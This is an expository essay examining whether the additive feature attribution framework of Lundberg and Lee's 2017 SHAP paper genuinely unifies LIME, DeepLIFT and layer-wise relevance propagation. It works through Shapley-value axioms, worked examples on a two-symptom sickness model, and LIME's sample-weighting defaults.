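# Does additive feature attribution unify LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation?

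## What the 2017 SHAP paper claimed

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number for how much it contributed to that prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu, where sneezing and a headache get positive numbers and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one because it counts against the diagnosis. Some methods compute these numbers by fitting a small linear model around the prediction, some by passing scores backwards through the layers of a neural network, and some by using a formula from cooperative game theory.

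Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A unified approach to interpreting model predictions*, argued that six of these methods share one form, a sum of per-feature scores, and that one way of choosing the scores, the Shapley value, is better than the rest. They named their version SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, reported that the paper had more than 29,000 citations on Google Scholar. An early description of the SHAP software on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, also advertised it as "uniting several previous methods". It is harder to settle how much the six methods have in common once they are all written as sums, and the answer depends on a few definitions.

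### Features that are present or missing

An explanation can use different features from the model's own inputs. A text classifier may take in word embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, while a useful explanation is given in terms of words. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, therefore also represent the input being explained as a vector of ones and zeros whose entries stand for things a person can recognise. Lundberg and Lee call this vector the simplified input and write it $x'$. A one means that the feature is present, and a zero means that it is missing.

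For text, the attribution has one entry for each word. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly, which made it look trustworthy, but the attribution gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

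In images, a single pixel is too small to mean anything, so LIME uses super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, and gives each patch one entry. For one photograph, Google's Inception network assigned probabilities of 0.32 to electric guitar, 0.24 to acoustic guitar and 0.21 to Labrador. The guitar was acoustic, but the patches that scored highest for "electric guitar" showed the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

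To score a feature, a method needs to know what the model does without it, and most models cannot take an input with holes in it. An image classifier needs a value for every pixel. The mapping $h_x$ fills the holes: it takes any vector $z'$ of ones and zeros and returns a complete input, with the original values where $z'$ has a one and some stand-in where it has a zero. van Batenburg illustrates this with a black-and-white picture cut into four quarters. There $h_x(0,1,1,0)$ is the same picture with the first and fourth quarters painted black, and $h_x(1,1,1,1)$ is the picture itself. The subscript is a reminder that the mapping belongs to the one input under explanation. (The preprint of the 2017 paper runs the mapping in the opposite direction, from the input to the ones and zeros, and writes $h_x^{-1}$ where van Batenburg writes $h_x$.)

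People choose different stand-ins for a missing patch. Ribeiro and colleagues grey it out, Lundberg and Lee describe LIME as filling it with an average of the neighbouring pixels, and van Batenburg uses black. The model will in general return different outputs for these three pictures, so the scores will differ too. The choice of entries also matters. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", switching patches on and off will not explain why.

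### The additive form and the six methods

Lundberg and Lee begin by treating an explanation as a model in its own right, a simple function $g$ that approximates the complicated model $f$ near one input. Their Definition 1 picks out the additive feature attribution methods, those whose explanation model is

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i .$$

Here $M$ is the number of features in the simplified input, $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, and $\phi_0$ is the base value, which should equal the model's output when every feature is missing. Only features that are present add their scores to the total. $g(z')$ is meant to be close to $f(h_x(z'))$ when $z'$ is close to $x'$. The definition contains no rule for finding the scores, and one can fairly ask whether it excludes any list of scores.

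The paper places six methods in the class:

- LIME switches random sets of features off, records the model's outputs, and fits $g$ to them by a linear regression that gives more weight to samples near the explained input. Ribeiro and colleagues write their linear model without a constant, so the match with Definition 1 takes one added term.
- DeepLIFT, which Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues designed for neural networks, compares the explained input with a reference input $r$ and passes the difference in output back through the layers. Its scores sum to $f(x)-f(r)$. Lundberg and Lee set $\phi_0=f(r)$ and let a zero mean that the input takes its reference value.
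- Layer-wise relevance propagation, from Sebastian Bach and colleagues, also distributes a network's output backwards over its inputs. Lundberg and Lee adopt a remark by Shrikumar and colleagues that it is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every reference activation at zero.
- Shapley regression values, from Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin, measure importance in linear models whose features are correlated. The method retrains the model on every subset of the features, and a missing feature is one left out of the training.
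- Shapley sampling values, from Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, avoid the retraining by averaging over values from the training data in place of the missing feature, and use a sample of the possible combinations.
- Quantitative Input Influence, from Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick, is a broader framework that includes a sampling scheme nearly identical to Shapley sampling values.

Shapley regression values, Shapley sampling values and Quantitative Input Influence already computed Shapley values, so half of the paper's list was united before 2017. In lecture slides, the paper's second author, Lee (2022), lists this earlier work and credits SHAP with having "popularized" the use of Shapley values in machine learning. Anything new in the unification concerns LIME, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation, whose inventors had derived their scores in other ways.

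### Three properties and the Shapley value

Let $f_x(S)$ be the model's output when the features in the set $S$ are present and the others are missing. This equals $f(h_x(z'))$, where $z'$ is 1 for the features in $S$ and 0 for the rest. Lundberg and Lee require the scores to satisfy three properties.

Local accuracy requires the base value and the scores to sum exactly to the output for the explained input:

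$$f(x) = g(x') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i x'_i .$$

van Batenburg adds explicitly that $\phi_0=f_x(\varnothing)$. Without some such condition one could choose any scores at all and let the constant absorb the difference.

Missingness requires that a feature absent from the explained input receive zero attribution, so if $x'_i=0$, then $\phi_i=0$. This has no effect when every entry of $x'$ is 1, as in the message described by its own words. Lundberg and Lee need the property to adapt a proof from game theory, and they state that all six methods satisfy it.

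Consistency compares two models, $f$ and $f'$. The marginal contribution of a feature is the change in output when that feature joins a given set of present features. If none of feature $i$'s marginal contributions is smaller in $f'$ than in $f$, then its score must not be smaller either. In symbols, write $\Delta_i(S) = f_x(S\cup\{i\}) - f_x(S)$ for the marginal contribution of feature $i$ to the set $S$, and $\Delta'_i(S)$ for the same difference in the model $f'$. If

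$$\Delta'_i(S) \ \ge\ \Delta_i(S) \quad \text{for every set } S \text{ without } i,$$

then $\phi_i(f',x) \ge \phi_i(f,x)$.

The Shapley value comes from the problem of dividing a team's earnings among its members when the team earns more, or less, than its members would separately. Let the members join one at a time, note how much the earnings change as each arrives, and average over all the orders in which they could have joined. With features for members and the model's output for earnings, this gives

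$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S\cup\{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is the set of all $M$ features. The fraction is the share of the $M!$ orders in which the members of $S$ come first, then $i$, then everyone else. (The version printed with Theorem 1 has its weights wrong. Taken literally it calls for the factorial of −1 once all features are present. According to *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a published comment on the theorem, Lundberg and Lee acknowledged the slip in an errata document.)

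A two-feature example from the 2017 paper makes a good test bed, because it is small enough to do by hand and awkward enough to separate the methods. A model computes a sickness score from two symptoms, fever and cough. The output is 0 with neither symptom, 5 with either one alone, and 2 with both. The patient has both, so $x'=(1,1)$, and a missing symptom is simply one that the patient does not have. If fever comes first, it takes the output from 0 to 5 and contributes 5; if it comes second, after cough, it takes the output from 5 down to 2 and contributes −3. The two orders count equally, so

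$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = \tfrac12(5-0) + \tfrac12(2-5) = 1 .$$

Cough gets 1 by the same sum. The base value is 0, and $0+1+1=2$, as local accuracy requires.

The resulting explanation model is $g(z') = z'_1 + z'_2$. It matches the model's output when both symptoms are present and when neither is, but for fever alone it gives 1 where the model gives 5. Local accuracy only requires $g$ to match the model on the input being explained, so scores can satisfy it even if $g$ is far off whenever only some of the features are present.

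If someone edits the model so that both symptoms together produce 6 instead of 2, fever still contributes 5 on its own, and its contribution after cough rises from −3 to 1. Neither contribution has fallen, so consistency requires that fever's score not fall. Its Shapley value rises from 1 to 3.

With three features the weights are no longer all equal. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* gives an invented example in which an analyst estimates the probability that a health worker has COVID-19 from three facts: no cough, a fever, and a positive swab. The estimate is 0.10 with no facts and 0.98 with all three. Fever adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.05 when it comes last, each in a third of the orders. When it comes second, it adds 0.10 after the missing cough and 0.03 after the swab, each in a sixth of the orders. The weighted average is about 0.07. The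 swab gets 0.84 and the missing cough −0.03, and the three values plus the base value of 0.10 add up to 0.98. Fever scores low largely because half of the orders put the swab before it, and fever adds little after a positive swab.

Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper states that, for a given $h_x$, exactly one additive explanation model satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, and that its scores are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee derive this from a 1985 result by the game theorist Peyton Young. The proof is disputed because van Batenburg and *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* both show that it relies on an unstated assumption of symmetry, meaning that features with equal marginal contributions must get equal scores.

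Because the theorem is stated "for a given $h_x$", it determines how to average marginal contributions but not what a missing feature is, so two people can compute Shapley values for the same prediction and get different numbers. Lundberg and Lee resolve this by defining SHAP values as the Shapley values obtained when $f_x(S)$ is the model's expected output given the known values of the features in $S$. The base value is then the average prediction. (Strictly, this no longer fits the scheme $f(h_x(z'))$, since an expectation is an average over many inputs and $h_x$ returns a single one.) The expectation is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee approximate it, first by treating the features as independent and then, more crudely, by treating the model as linear, which amounts to replacing each missing feature with its average value. They use this last step to argue that DeepLIFT approximates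 SHAP values if its reference input is taken to be an average input.

### From approximations to a class

A year before Definition 1, Lundberg and Lee (2016) had already related the methods this way in a short workshop paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, which connected each method to a single quantity they called expectation Shapley values. According to the paper, LIME's published examples approximated these values with a different kernel, the rule that weights the samples in the regression. DeepLIFT gave the expectation Shapley values of a linearised version of the network. Relevance propagation also approximated the values, and differed from DeepLIFT mainly in its reference. Shapley regression values computed them by brute force. Lundberg and Lee said they were extending the work of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, and they did not yet include Quantitative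 Input Influence.

In 2016, the additive form was an assumption. The result was that if $g$ is a sum of this kind and satisfies efficiency (later called local accuracy), symmetry and monotonicity (later called consistency), then the scores must be Shapley values. The 2017 paper used the additive form to define a class that included the six methods. It also added missingness to the list of properties and dropped symmetry.

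The claim that LIME approximates Shapley values can be tested numerically. In Lundberg and Lee's own comparison in the workshop paper, LIME's standard kernel reversed the direction of some estimated effects on a decision tree that used all ten of its features, which makes it a loose approximation. The claim that LIME belongs to the additive class requires only that its output can be written as a sum, which is much easier to establish and tells a user much less. Lundberg and Lee make both claims in the 2017 paper, defining the class in one section and still describing SHAP values in the introduction as a measure "that other methods approximate".

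### Three claims under one heading

It helps to take the argument of the 2017 paper apart, since its pieces need different kinds of support.

One claim is that the six methods share a form. The claim is algebraic. To check it, one works out what $h_x$ and $\phi_0$ must be in each method for the sum to be correct, and asks whether the method's inventors would recognise them.

Another claim is that only one rule of that form has all the desired properties. This is a mathematical claim, and it holds if symmetry is among the premises. It follows that any additive method whose scores differ from the Shapley values for the same $h_x$ must violate at least one of local accuracy, missingness, consistency and symmetry. Lundberg and Lee regard symmetry as redundant and take missingness as given for all six methods, so they conclude that such a method violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

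Lundberg and Lee go beyond the theorem when they write that it gives a "strong incentive for all additive feature attribution methods to use SHAP values" and propose revised versions of LIME and DeepLIFT for that purpose. Proving that LIME's scores lack a property does not prove that a user of LIME should want that property. That depends on what the scores are for and on accepting their meaning of "missing", which Theorem 1 does not address. Lundberg and Lee seem to have noticed this gap, because they add experiments at this point, including one that put the sickness example to 30 people recruited online. That study assumes that a good explanation agrees with the one given by people who understand the model.

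NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published its reviews alongside it. One reviewer found local accuracy too restrictive. Another called the argument for the superiority of SHAP values "contentious" and thought that the examples in the user study favoured SHAP by design. As a counterexample, this reviewer described a filter in an image network that outputs a positive number when it detects a certain pattern and zero otherwise. If the input is white noise, the filter outputs zero. A person would probably say that no pixel mattered, but SHAP values may be positive for pixels that resemble the pattern and negative for the others. The reviewer still supported acceptance, and noted that the paper's recommendation was already having an effect, since DeepLIFT's developers had cited early versions of the paper to justify changes to their method.

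## Arbitrary scores written in the additive form

Suppose someone explains the sickness example with invented numbers: 40 for fever, −3 for cough and a base value of 7. The explanation model is then $g(z') = 7 + 40z'_1 - 3z'_2$. This is a linear function of binary variables, and Definition 1 requires nothing else, so a "method" that returns these three numbers every time is an additive feature attribution method. For the patient with both symptoms, $g$ gives 44 and the model gives 2. (This and the other calculations on the sickness example below are own calculations. Only the model's four outputs come from Lundberg and Lee.)

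Any other numbers would also fit Definition 1. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017), a follow-up to the SHAP paper, describes the class as covering every method that explains an output as a sum of real numbers, one for each input feature. Even this is slightly too narrow, since the invented numbers do not add up to the output. One of the NIPS reviewers asked whether the Shapley value could also be linked to gradient-based methods, which score a pixel by how strongly the output responds to a small change in it. Those methods already fit Definition 1, because a gradient map consists of one number per pixel. That LIME, DeepLIFT and relevance propagation all fit the definition is therefore very weak evidence that they have anything in common.

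### Adding local accuracy

Requiring local accuracy does not rule out any scores if the base value is free, because $\phi_0$ can be chosen to make the sum equal the model's output. For example, the scores 40 and −3 give the required output of 2 when $\phi_0$ is −35.

The property only has force once $\phi_0$ must equal the output with every feature missing. If all $M$ features are present, local accuracy then becomes

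$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i = f(x) - f_x(\varnothing),$$

which is one linear equation in $M$ unknowns. It leaves $M-1$ scores free. (If only $k$ features are present, missingness sets the other scores to zero and $k-1$ remain free.) With a photograph cut into 50 patches, one can make up 49 scores and use the last one to correct the total.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) remarks that this property can be seen as part of the framing of the attribution problem. That seems right, because the equation fixes the amount to be divided among the features but barely constrains how to divide it.

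In the sickness example, the equation is $\phi_{\text{fever}} + \phi_{\text{cough}} = 2$. The Shapley values (1, 1) satisfy it, and so do (2, 0) and (100, −98).

### Fit

The scores (100, −98) seem wrong because they describe the model so badly. Lundberg and Lee write that local methods "try to ensure" a good approximation near the explained input, but this requirement appears in the text around Definition 1 and not in the definition itself. The table compares the predictions of four explanation models with the sickness model's output.

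| Base value | Fever | Cough | Neither (model: 0) | Fever only (model: 5) | Cough only (model: 5) | Both (model: 2) | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 34 |
| 0 | 100 | −98 | 0 | 100 | −98 | 2 | 19,634 |
| 8 | −3 | −3 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 64 |

With the base value at 0, the Shapley values have the smallest sum of squared errors of any locally accurate list of scores. If fever gets $t$ and cough gets $2-t$, the sum is $2(t-1)^2 + 32$, which is lowest at $t=1$. The arbitrary-looking scores (2, 0) give 34, only slightly more than the minimum of 32.

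The last row shows the result of taking "near the explained input" literally. The inputs nearest to a patient with both symptoms are the two in which one symptom is missing. A base value of 8 and a score of −3 for each symptom reproduce the model exactly on all three inputs, but they give a sickness score of 8 for somebody with no symptoms. Each symptom's score is negative, whereas its Shapley value is positive. Both explanations have some basis in the model. The negative scores match the model in that removing one symptom from this patient raises the output by 3.

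No additive explanation can match all four outputs, because $g$ adds the same amount for fever whether or not the patient has a cough, while the model adds 5 in one case and −3 in the other. The problem gets worse with more features. With ten features, $g$ must match 1,024 outputs using 11 numbers. If Definition 1 required an exact fit, it would apply only to models that were already additive in their on/off features. If it required a best fit, it would have to specify which inputs count and by how much, and LIME and SHAP differ on this. Lundberg and Lee understandably left fit out, but their definition therefore admits all four rows of the table.

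### What the form excludes

The form does exclude some explanations. "If the patient has exactly one of the two symptoms, the score is 5" is a rule. "Without the cough, the score would have been 5" is a counterfactual. Both are true of the sickness model, and arguably more informative than (1, 1), but neither assigns a number to each feature. Another explanation outside the class is

$$g(z') = 5z'_1 + 5z'_2 - 8z'_1z'_2,$$

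which reproduces all four outputs by giving the combination of fever and cough a term of its own. Lundberg and Lee name interaction effects and new classes of explanation model as directions for future work.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, draw much the same boundary. They treat explanation as a broad category that includes rules, counterfactuals, examples and concepts, and attribution as the narrow problem of dividing one prediction into contributions from its features. The additive form separates attribution from other kinds of explanation. It does not exclude any method that returns one number per feature, as all six methods in the 2017 paper do.

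### A list of scores and a rule for producing them

One can check a single list of scores for local accuracy by adding them up, and for missingness by looking at the absent features. Consistency compares a feature's score in one model with its score in another, so a single list such as (2, 0) cannot be called inconsistent. The property applies to a rule that produces scores for every model. Van Batenburg treats an explanation this way, as a function $\phi(f,x)$ of the model and the input.

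The three properties of Theorem 1, as printed, do not rule out (100, −98). One rule that satisfies all three uses the Shapley values but, for patients with both symptoms, adds 99 to fever's score and subtracts 99 from cough's. The two adjustments cancel, so the rule is locally accurate. It gives absent symptoms no score, so it satisfies missingness. It is also consistent, because the adjustments are the same for every model, and so a change of model that does not lower a feature's Shapley value does not lower its adjusted score either. On the sickness example, the rule returns (100, −98). The same construction can produce any list of scores with the right total, for any number of features.

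Some more sensible rules also have all three properties without giving the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that multiplies three on/off features, all of them on, where a missing feature is almost certainly off. The Shapley value gives each feature a third. A rule that adds the features in one fixed order gives the last one 1 and the others nothing, and it also has the three properties. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* generalises this to any weighted average over the orders, and gives a reason to weight them unequally. Doctors almost always examine an injured arm before they X-ray it, so the order in which the X-ray comes first may deserve less weight. In the sickness example, giving weight 5/8 to "fever first" and 3/8 to "cough first" yields exactly (2, 0).

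Adding symmetry determines the scores uniquely. In the sickness example, fever and cough have equal marginal contributions, so symmetry requires them to split the total of 2 equally. This argument doesn't use consistency, so the example gives no reason to require it.

If cough alone instead gives 3 and the model's other outputs stay the same, fever contributes 5 when it comes first and −1 when it comes after cough. Fever makes the same contributions in a second model with outputs 0, 5, 5 and 4. Since neither model gives fever a smaller contribution than the other, consistency applies in both directions, and fever must get the same score in both. In the second model the symptoms are interchangeable and share a total of 4, so fever gets 2. Fever must therefore also get 2 in the first model, which leaves 0 for cough. These scores are the Shapley values, obtained here without averaging over orders.

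In that argument, the additive form only gives the scores a total. van Batenburg's corrected theorem is stated without an explanation model $g$. It says that only one function $\phi(f,x)$ satisfies local accuracy, missingness, and versions of symmetry and consistency restricted to the features present in the explained input. Without this restriction, the properties can contradict each other. Suppose the model returns 0 with no features, 1 with either of two features and 2 with both, and the explained input has only the first feature. Missingness requires a score of 0 for the second feature, and symmetry then requires 0 for the first, but local accuracy requires the scores to sum to the output of 1.

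The uniqueness therefore comes from requiring all the properties together. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) likewise states that, for any two of the three axioms it uses, some other attribution satisfies both and fails the third.

### Regression as a stricter test

The class of additive feature attribution methods might be narrowed by requiring that a method's scores solve a weighted regression. LIME finds its scores this way, and Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values also solve a weighted regression. The requirement seems to exclude invented scores while keeping serious methods.

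A theorem from game theory makes this doubtful. A value, in that field, is a rule that takes a game, meaning the worth of every possible team, and returns one number per player. The rule is linear if adding two games together adds up their scores, and doubling a game doubles them. Faigle and Grabisch (2018), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games*, prove that every least-squares problem with linear constraints yields a linear value, and that every linear value solves some such problem. The proof of the second half takes one line. Given a linear value $\Phi$ and a game $v$, consider

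$$\min_{x}\ \lVert \Phi(v) - x \rVert^2 .$$

The solution is $x=\Phi(v)$, so the value solves the problem of approximating itself.

Linearity does little to distinguish one scoring rule from another. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, give a three-player game in which the full team is worth 8, and score each player by the average worth of the teams that include that player. The scores are 4.25, 5 and 6, which add up to 15.25 rather than 8. The player who scores 4.25 adds exactly 1 to every team. The rule is still linear, so it too is the solution to a least-squares problem.

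It would be unfair to stop there, because the one-line proof relies on choosing the target of the regression after the fact. LIME and SHAP fit the additive form to the model's own outputs. Faigle and Grabisch treat this narrower kind of problem separately. Write $v(S)=f_x(S)-f_x(\varnothing)$, let $F$ be the set of all features, and give each set of features a weight $\alpha_S$. The problem is then

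$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{S} \alpha_S \Bigl( v(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i \Bigr)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in F} \phi_i = v(F).$$

For the sickness example, with weight $\alpha_1$ on "fever only" and $\alpha_2$ on "cough only", the solution is

$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = \frac{5\alpha_1 - 3\alpha_2}{\alpha_1 + \alpha_2}.$$

Equal weights give the Shapley values, and weights in the ratio 5 to 3 give (2, 0). With positive weights, fever's score always lies between −3 and 5, so this test rejects (100, −98). If negative weights are allowed, it no longer does, because weights of 103 and −95 give fever a score of 100. Faigle and Grabisch point out that the problem still has a unique solution for some negative weights. But a negative weight improves an explanation's fit when it gets an output wrong, which seems hard to defend for this purpose.

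Fitting the model's outputs with positive weights is a real but loose condition, and the methods differ mostly in their weights. Different weights and constraints give different well-known values. Faigle and Grabisch cite a result that equal weights without the constraint give the Banzhaf value, the plain average of a feature's marginal contributions over all sets of the other features. (This holds if the regression also fits a constant.) For the product of three features, the Banzhaf value is 1/4 for each feature, which adds up to 3/4 instead of 1 (own calculation).

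### The case for a common format

The additive form excludes almost nothing, but it can still be useful as notation. Sarpong and Commey list attribution methods that researchers have stated in terms of cooperative games, path integrals, gradients, perturbation distributions and rules for propagating scores through a network. These differences make it hard to notice when two methods satisfy the same condition. Once one writes the scores as a list and names a base value, DeepLIFT's "summation-to-delta", the game theorists' "efficiency", the "completeness" in Sarpong and Commey's survey and the "local accuracy" of the 2017 paper are all the same equation.

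Every method can then be checked for the same properties. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* reports that the existing attribution methods for ensembles of decision trees had local accuracy and missingness but lacked consistency. Stating this specific finding about widely used methods requires a shared set of properties. Gevaert and Saeys go further and classify rules by their properties. Linear rules can use any linear combination of the outputs. Requiring a score of zero for any feature that never changes the output leaves only combinations of marginal contributions. Further properties narrow these to weighted averages, then to averages over feature orders, and finally to the Shapley value.

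A NIPS reviewer praised the paper for bringing a theoretical framework to a field in which most methods "were developed ad-hoc". *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), which proposes a framework with stricter membership conditions, lists the additive class among work that showed connections between disparate methods.

This is a good reason to ask the questions, but they still have to be answered separately for each method. Sarpong and Commey argue that when two methods disagree, asking which is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. Gevaert and Saeys are less hopeful that choosing axioms can settle disagreements, since methods that satisfy the same axioms can still contradict each other in practice. One reason is that the axioms, like Theorem 1, assume that the meaning of a missing feature has already been decided.

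## LIME and its weighting of samples

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) suits the additive form better than DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from a sum and searches for the scores that make the sum match the model, whereas the other two methods compute scores that can be arranged as a sum afterwards. Definition 1 therefore describes what LIME's algorithm does. According to Lundberg and Lee, LIME must still violate local accuracy, consistency or both. Which it violates depends on how it weights its samples.

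### From an input to a list of scores

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of an input $x$ as the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g).$$

The first term measures how badly $g$ matches the model $f$ near $x$, and the second measures how complicated $g$ is. In principle $g$ could be a decision tree or a list of rules, but the version they built uses linear models. The first term is then a weighted sum of squared errors over a set of sampled simplified inputs $z'$:

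$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $z=h_x(z')$, $\pi_x$ is the kernel, and $D$ is a distance measure. The kernel width $\sigma$ controls how quickly a sample's weight falls with distance from $x$.

In the paper's scheme, LIME draws a sample by picking how many of the features present in $x'$ to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picking which ones. It stores the model's output with the sample's weight. A feature absent from $x'$ is absent from every sample, so its score does not affect the fit. The complexity penalty therefore leaves that score at zero, which means LIME satisfies missingness.

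In the last step, the regression, Ribeiro and colleagues allow at most $K$ scores to differ from zero, since a person can't take in hundreds. They select the features with the Lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes many coefficients to exactly zero, and then compute the selected features' scores by ordinary least squares. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the Inception image network took around ten minutes.

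The LIME package's documentation describes a slightly different last step. By default, the package fits a ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients without removing any. If the user wants six features or fewer, the package adds them one at a time; otherwise, it fits all of them and keeps the largest. It also fits a constant, which serves as $\phi_0$, and returns it with the scores.

### The default settings

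The package samples differently for each kind of data.

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a zero | The word is deleted | A stand-in replaces the patch | The value falls in a different bin or category |
| Sampling | Number of words to delete first, then which words | Each patch on or off with equal probability | Each column separately, following the training data |
| Distance | Cosine, multiplied by 100 | Cosine | Euclidean |
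| Kernel width | 25 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Cosine distance depends on the angle between two vectors. If all $M$ features are present in the explained input and $k$ of them in the sample, it equals $1-\sqrt{k/M}$. The widths for text and images look very different but have the same effect, because the factor of 100 cancels out. The code also takes the square root of the exponential in the formula above, which amounts to making $\sigma$ larger by a factor of $\sqrt2$. With both details included, an image with half its patches missing gets a weight of 0.50, and one with three quarters missing gets 0.14, where the intact image gets 1. (These are own calculations, as are the other worked numbers below unless a source is named.)

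The kernel is flatter for tables. The squared Euclidean distance between two on/off vectors is the number of entries in which they differ. A sample that differs from the row being explained in every column gets a weight of 0.41, regardless of the number of columns.

With tabular data, LIME also departs from simple on/off inputs. Suppose it is explaining a prediction for a 42-year-old. The package divides the age column into quartiles, and 42 might fall in the one from 38 to 50. For each sample, LIME draws a quartile at random and then an age within it. The entry for age is 1 if the sample falls in the same quartile as the person, so a "present" age can be 39 or 49. For a category such as occupation, the entry is 1 if the sample has the same occupation as the person.

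No single mapping $h_x$ does this, because the same vector $z'$ produces a different row each time. A vector of ones also usually doesn't return the row being explained. One can still write the result in additive form by letting $f_x(S)$ be the model's average output over all rows that match the explained row on the features in $S$. But then, even if $g$ fitted perfectly, $g(x')$ would be the average output for people roughly like this one.

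A user can also turn off the binning. The regression then uses the numerical values instead of bins, and the score for age becomes a slope, the change in output as age rises. Definition 1 multiplies each score by one or zero, but a slope multiplies a quantity, so LIME in this mode falls outside the class as defined. By default, it also samples around the average of the training data, so only the kernel makes the explanation local, though the user can ask for samples centred on the explained row.

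### Local accuracy on the sickness example

Take the sickness model, whose output is 0 with neither symptom, 5 with one and 2 with both. There are only four on/off inputs, so no random sampling is necessary. Suppose the patient with both symptoms has weight 1, each input with one symptom missing has weight 1/2, and the input with neither has weight 1/4. The symptoms are interchangeable, so they get the same score $b$. With $a$ for the constant, the regression minimises

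$$(a+2b-2)^2 + 2\cdot\tfrac12\,(a+b-5)^2 + \tfrac14\,a^2 .$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives $\tfrac94a+3b=7$ and $3a+5b=9$, so $a=32/9$ and $b=-1/3$. The explanation model is

$$g(z')=\tfrac{32}{9}-\tfrac13 z'_1-\tfrac13 z'_2 .$$

This gives 26/9, or about 2.89, for the patient with both symptoms, while the model gives 2. It gives 32/9 for a person with neither symptom, while the model gives 0. Local accuracy in the strict sense requires both values to match the model's, and neither does. The two symptoms' scores add up to −2/3, but they should add up to 2.

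The scores also depend heavily on how fast the weights fall.

| Weight lost per missing symptom | Constant | Score of each symptom | $g$ with both symptoms (model: 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all weights equal) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Half | 3.56 | −0.33 | 2.89 |
| Three quarters | 5.12 | −1.40 | 2.32 |
| 99% | 7.84 | −2.92 | 2.001 |

With equal weights, the scores happen to equal the Shapley values, but local accuracy still fails because of the constant. As the kernel gets narrower, the fit at the explained input improves and the constant moves further from 0. The explanation approaches the earlier one, which has a base value of 8 and scores of −3.

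The scores change sign between the first two rows, when each missing symptom multiplies the weight by 0.6. For a dataset with two columns, the default kernel width gives a factor of 0.41 by the published formula and 0.64 with the square root in the code, which the paper doesn't mention. If LIME queried each of the four inputs equally often, the square root alone would move both scores from −0.67 to 0.13, so both symptoms would switch from evidence against sickness to evidence for it.

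### When LIME is consistent

A closer look at the −1/3 helps with consistency. Fever contributes 5 when it is the only symptom and −3 when cough is already there, and

$$\tfrac13(5)+\tfrac23(-3)=-\tfrac13 .$$

So the score is an average of marginal contributions, with more weight on the contribution made near the explained input. The same is true for any number of features if the weight of each sample is a product of one factor per feature.

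To see why, scale the weights so that they add up to 1 and read them as probabilities. If they factorise, the weight of the sample in which exactly the features in $S$ are present is

$$w(S)=\prod_{j\in S}p_j\prod_{j\notin S}(1-p_j),$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that feature $j$ is present. In the sickness example $p$ is 2/3 for both symptoms, which gives weights of 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9, in the same proportions as before. Let $X_j$ be 1 when feature $j$ is present and 0 otherwise. Because the weights factorise, these variables are independent of each other.

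A least-squares fit with a constant leaves errors that have zero covariance with each $X_i$. Independence removes all the terms that involve two different features, and what remains is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(f_x,X_i)=\phi_i\,p_i(1-p_i).$$

The covariance on the left equals $p_i(1-p_i)$ times the difference between the mean output with feature $i$ present and the mean output with it missing. The common factor cancels, so $\phi_i$ is that difference. Independence also means that the other features have the same distribution whether or not $i$ is present, so one can subtract the outputs set by set:

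$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\ \Bigl[\ \prod_{j\in S}p_j\prod_{j\notin S,\,j\ne i}(1-p_j)\Bigr]\ \Delta_i(S).$$

The quantities in brackets are positive and add up to 1, so they are the weights in an average of feature $i$'s marginal contributions. Consistency follows, because a change of model that lowers none of these contributions can't lower their average.

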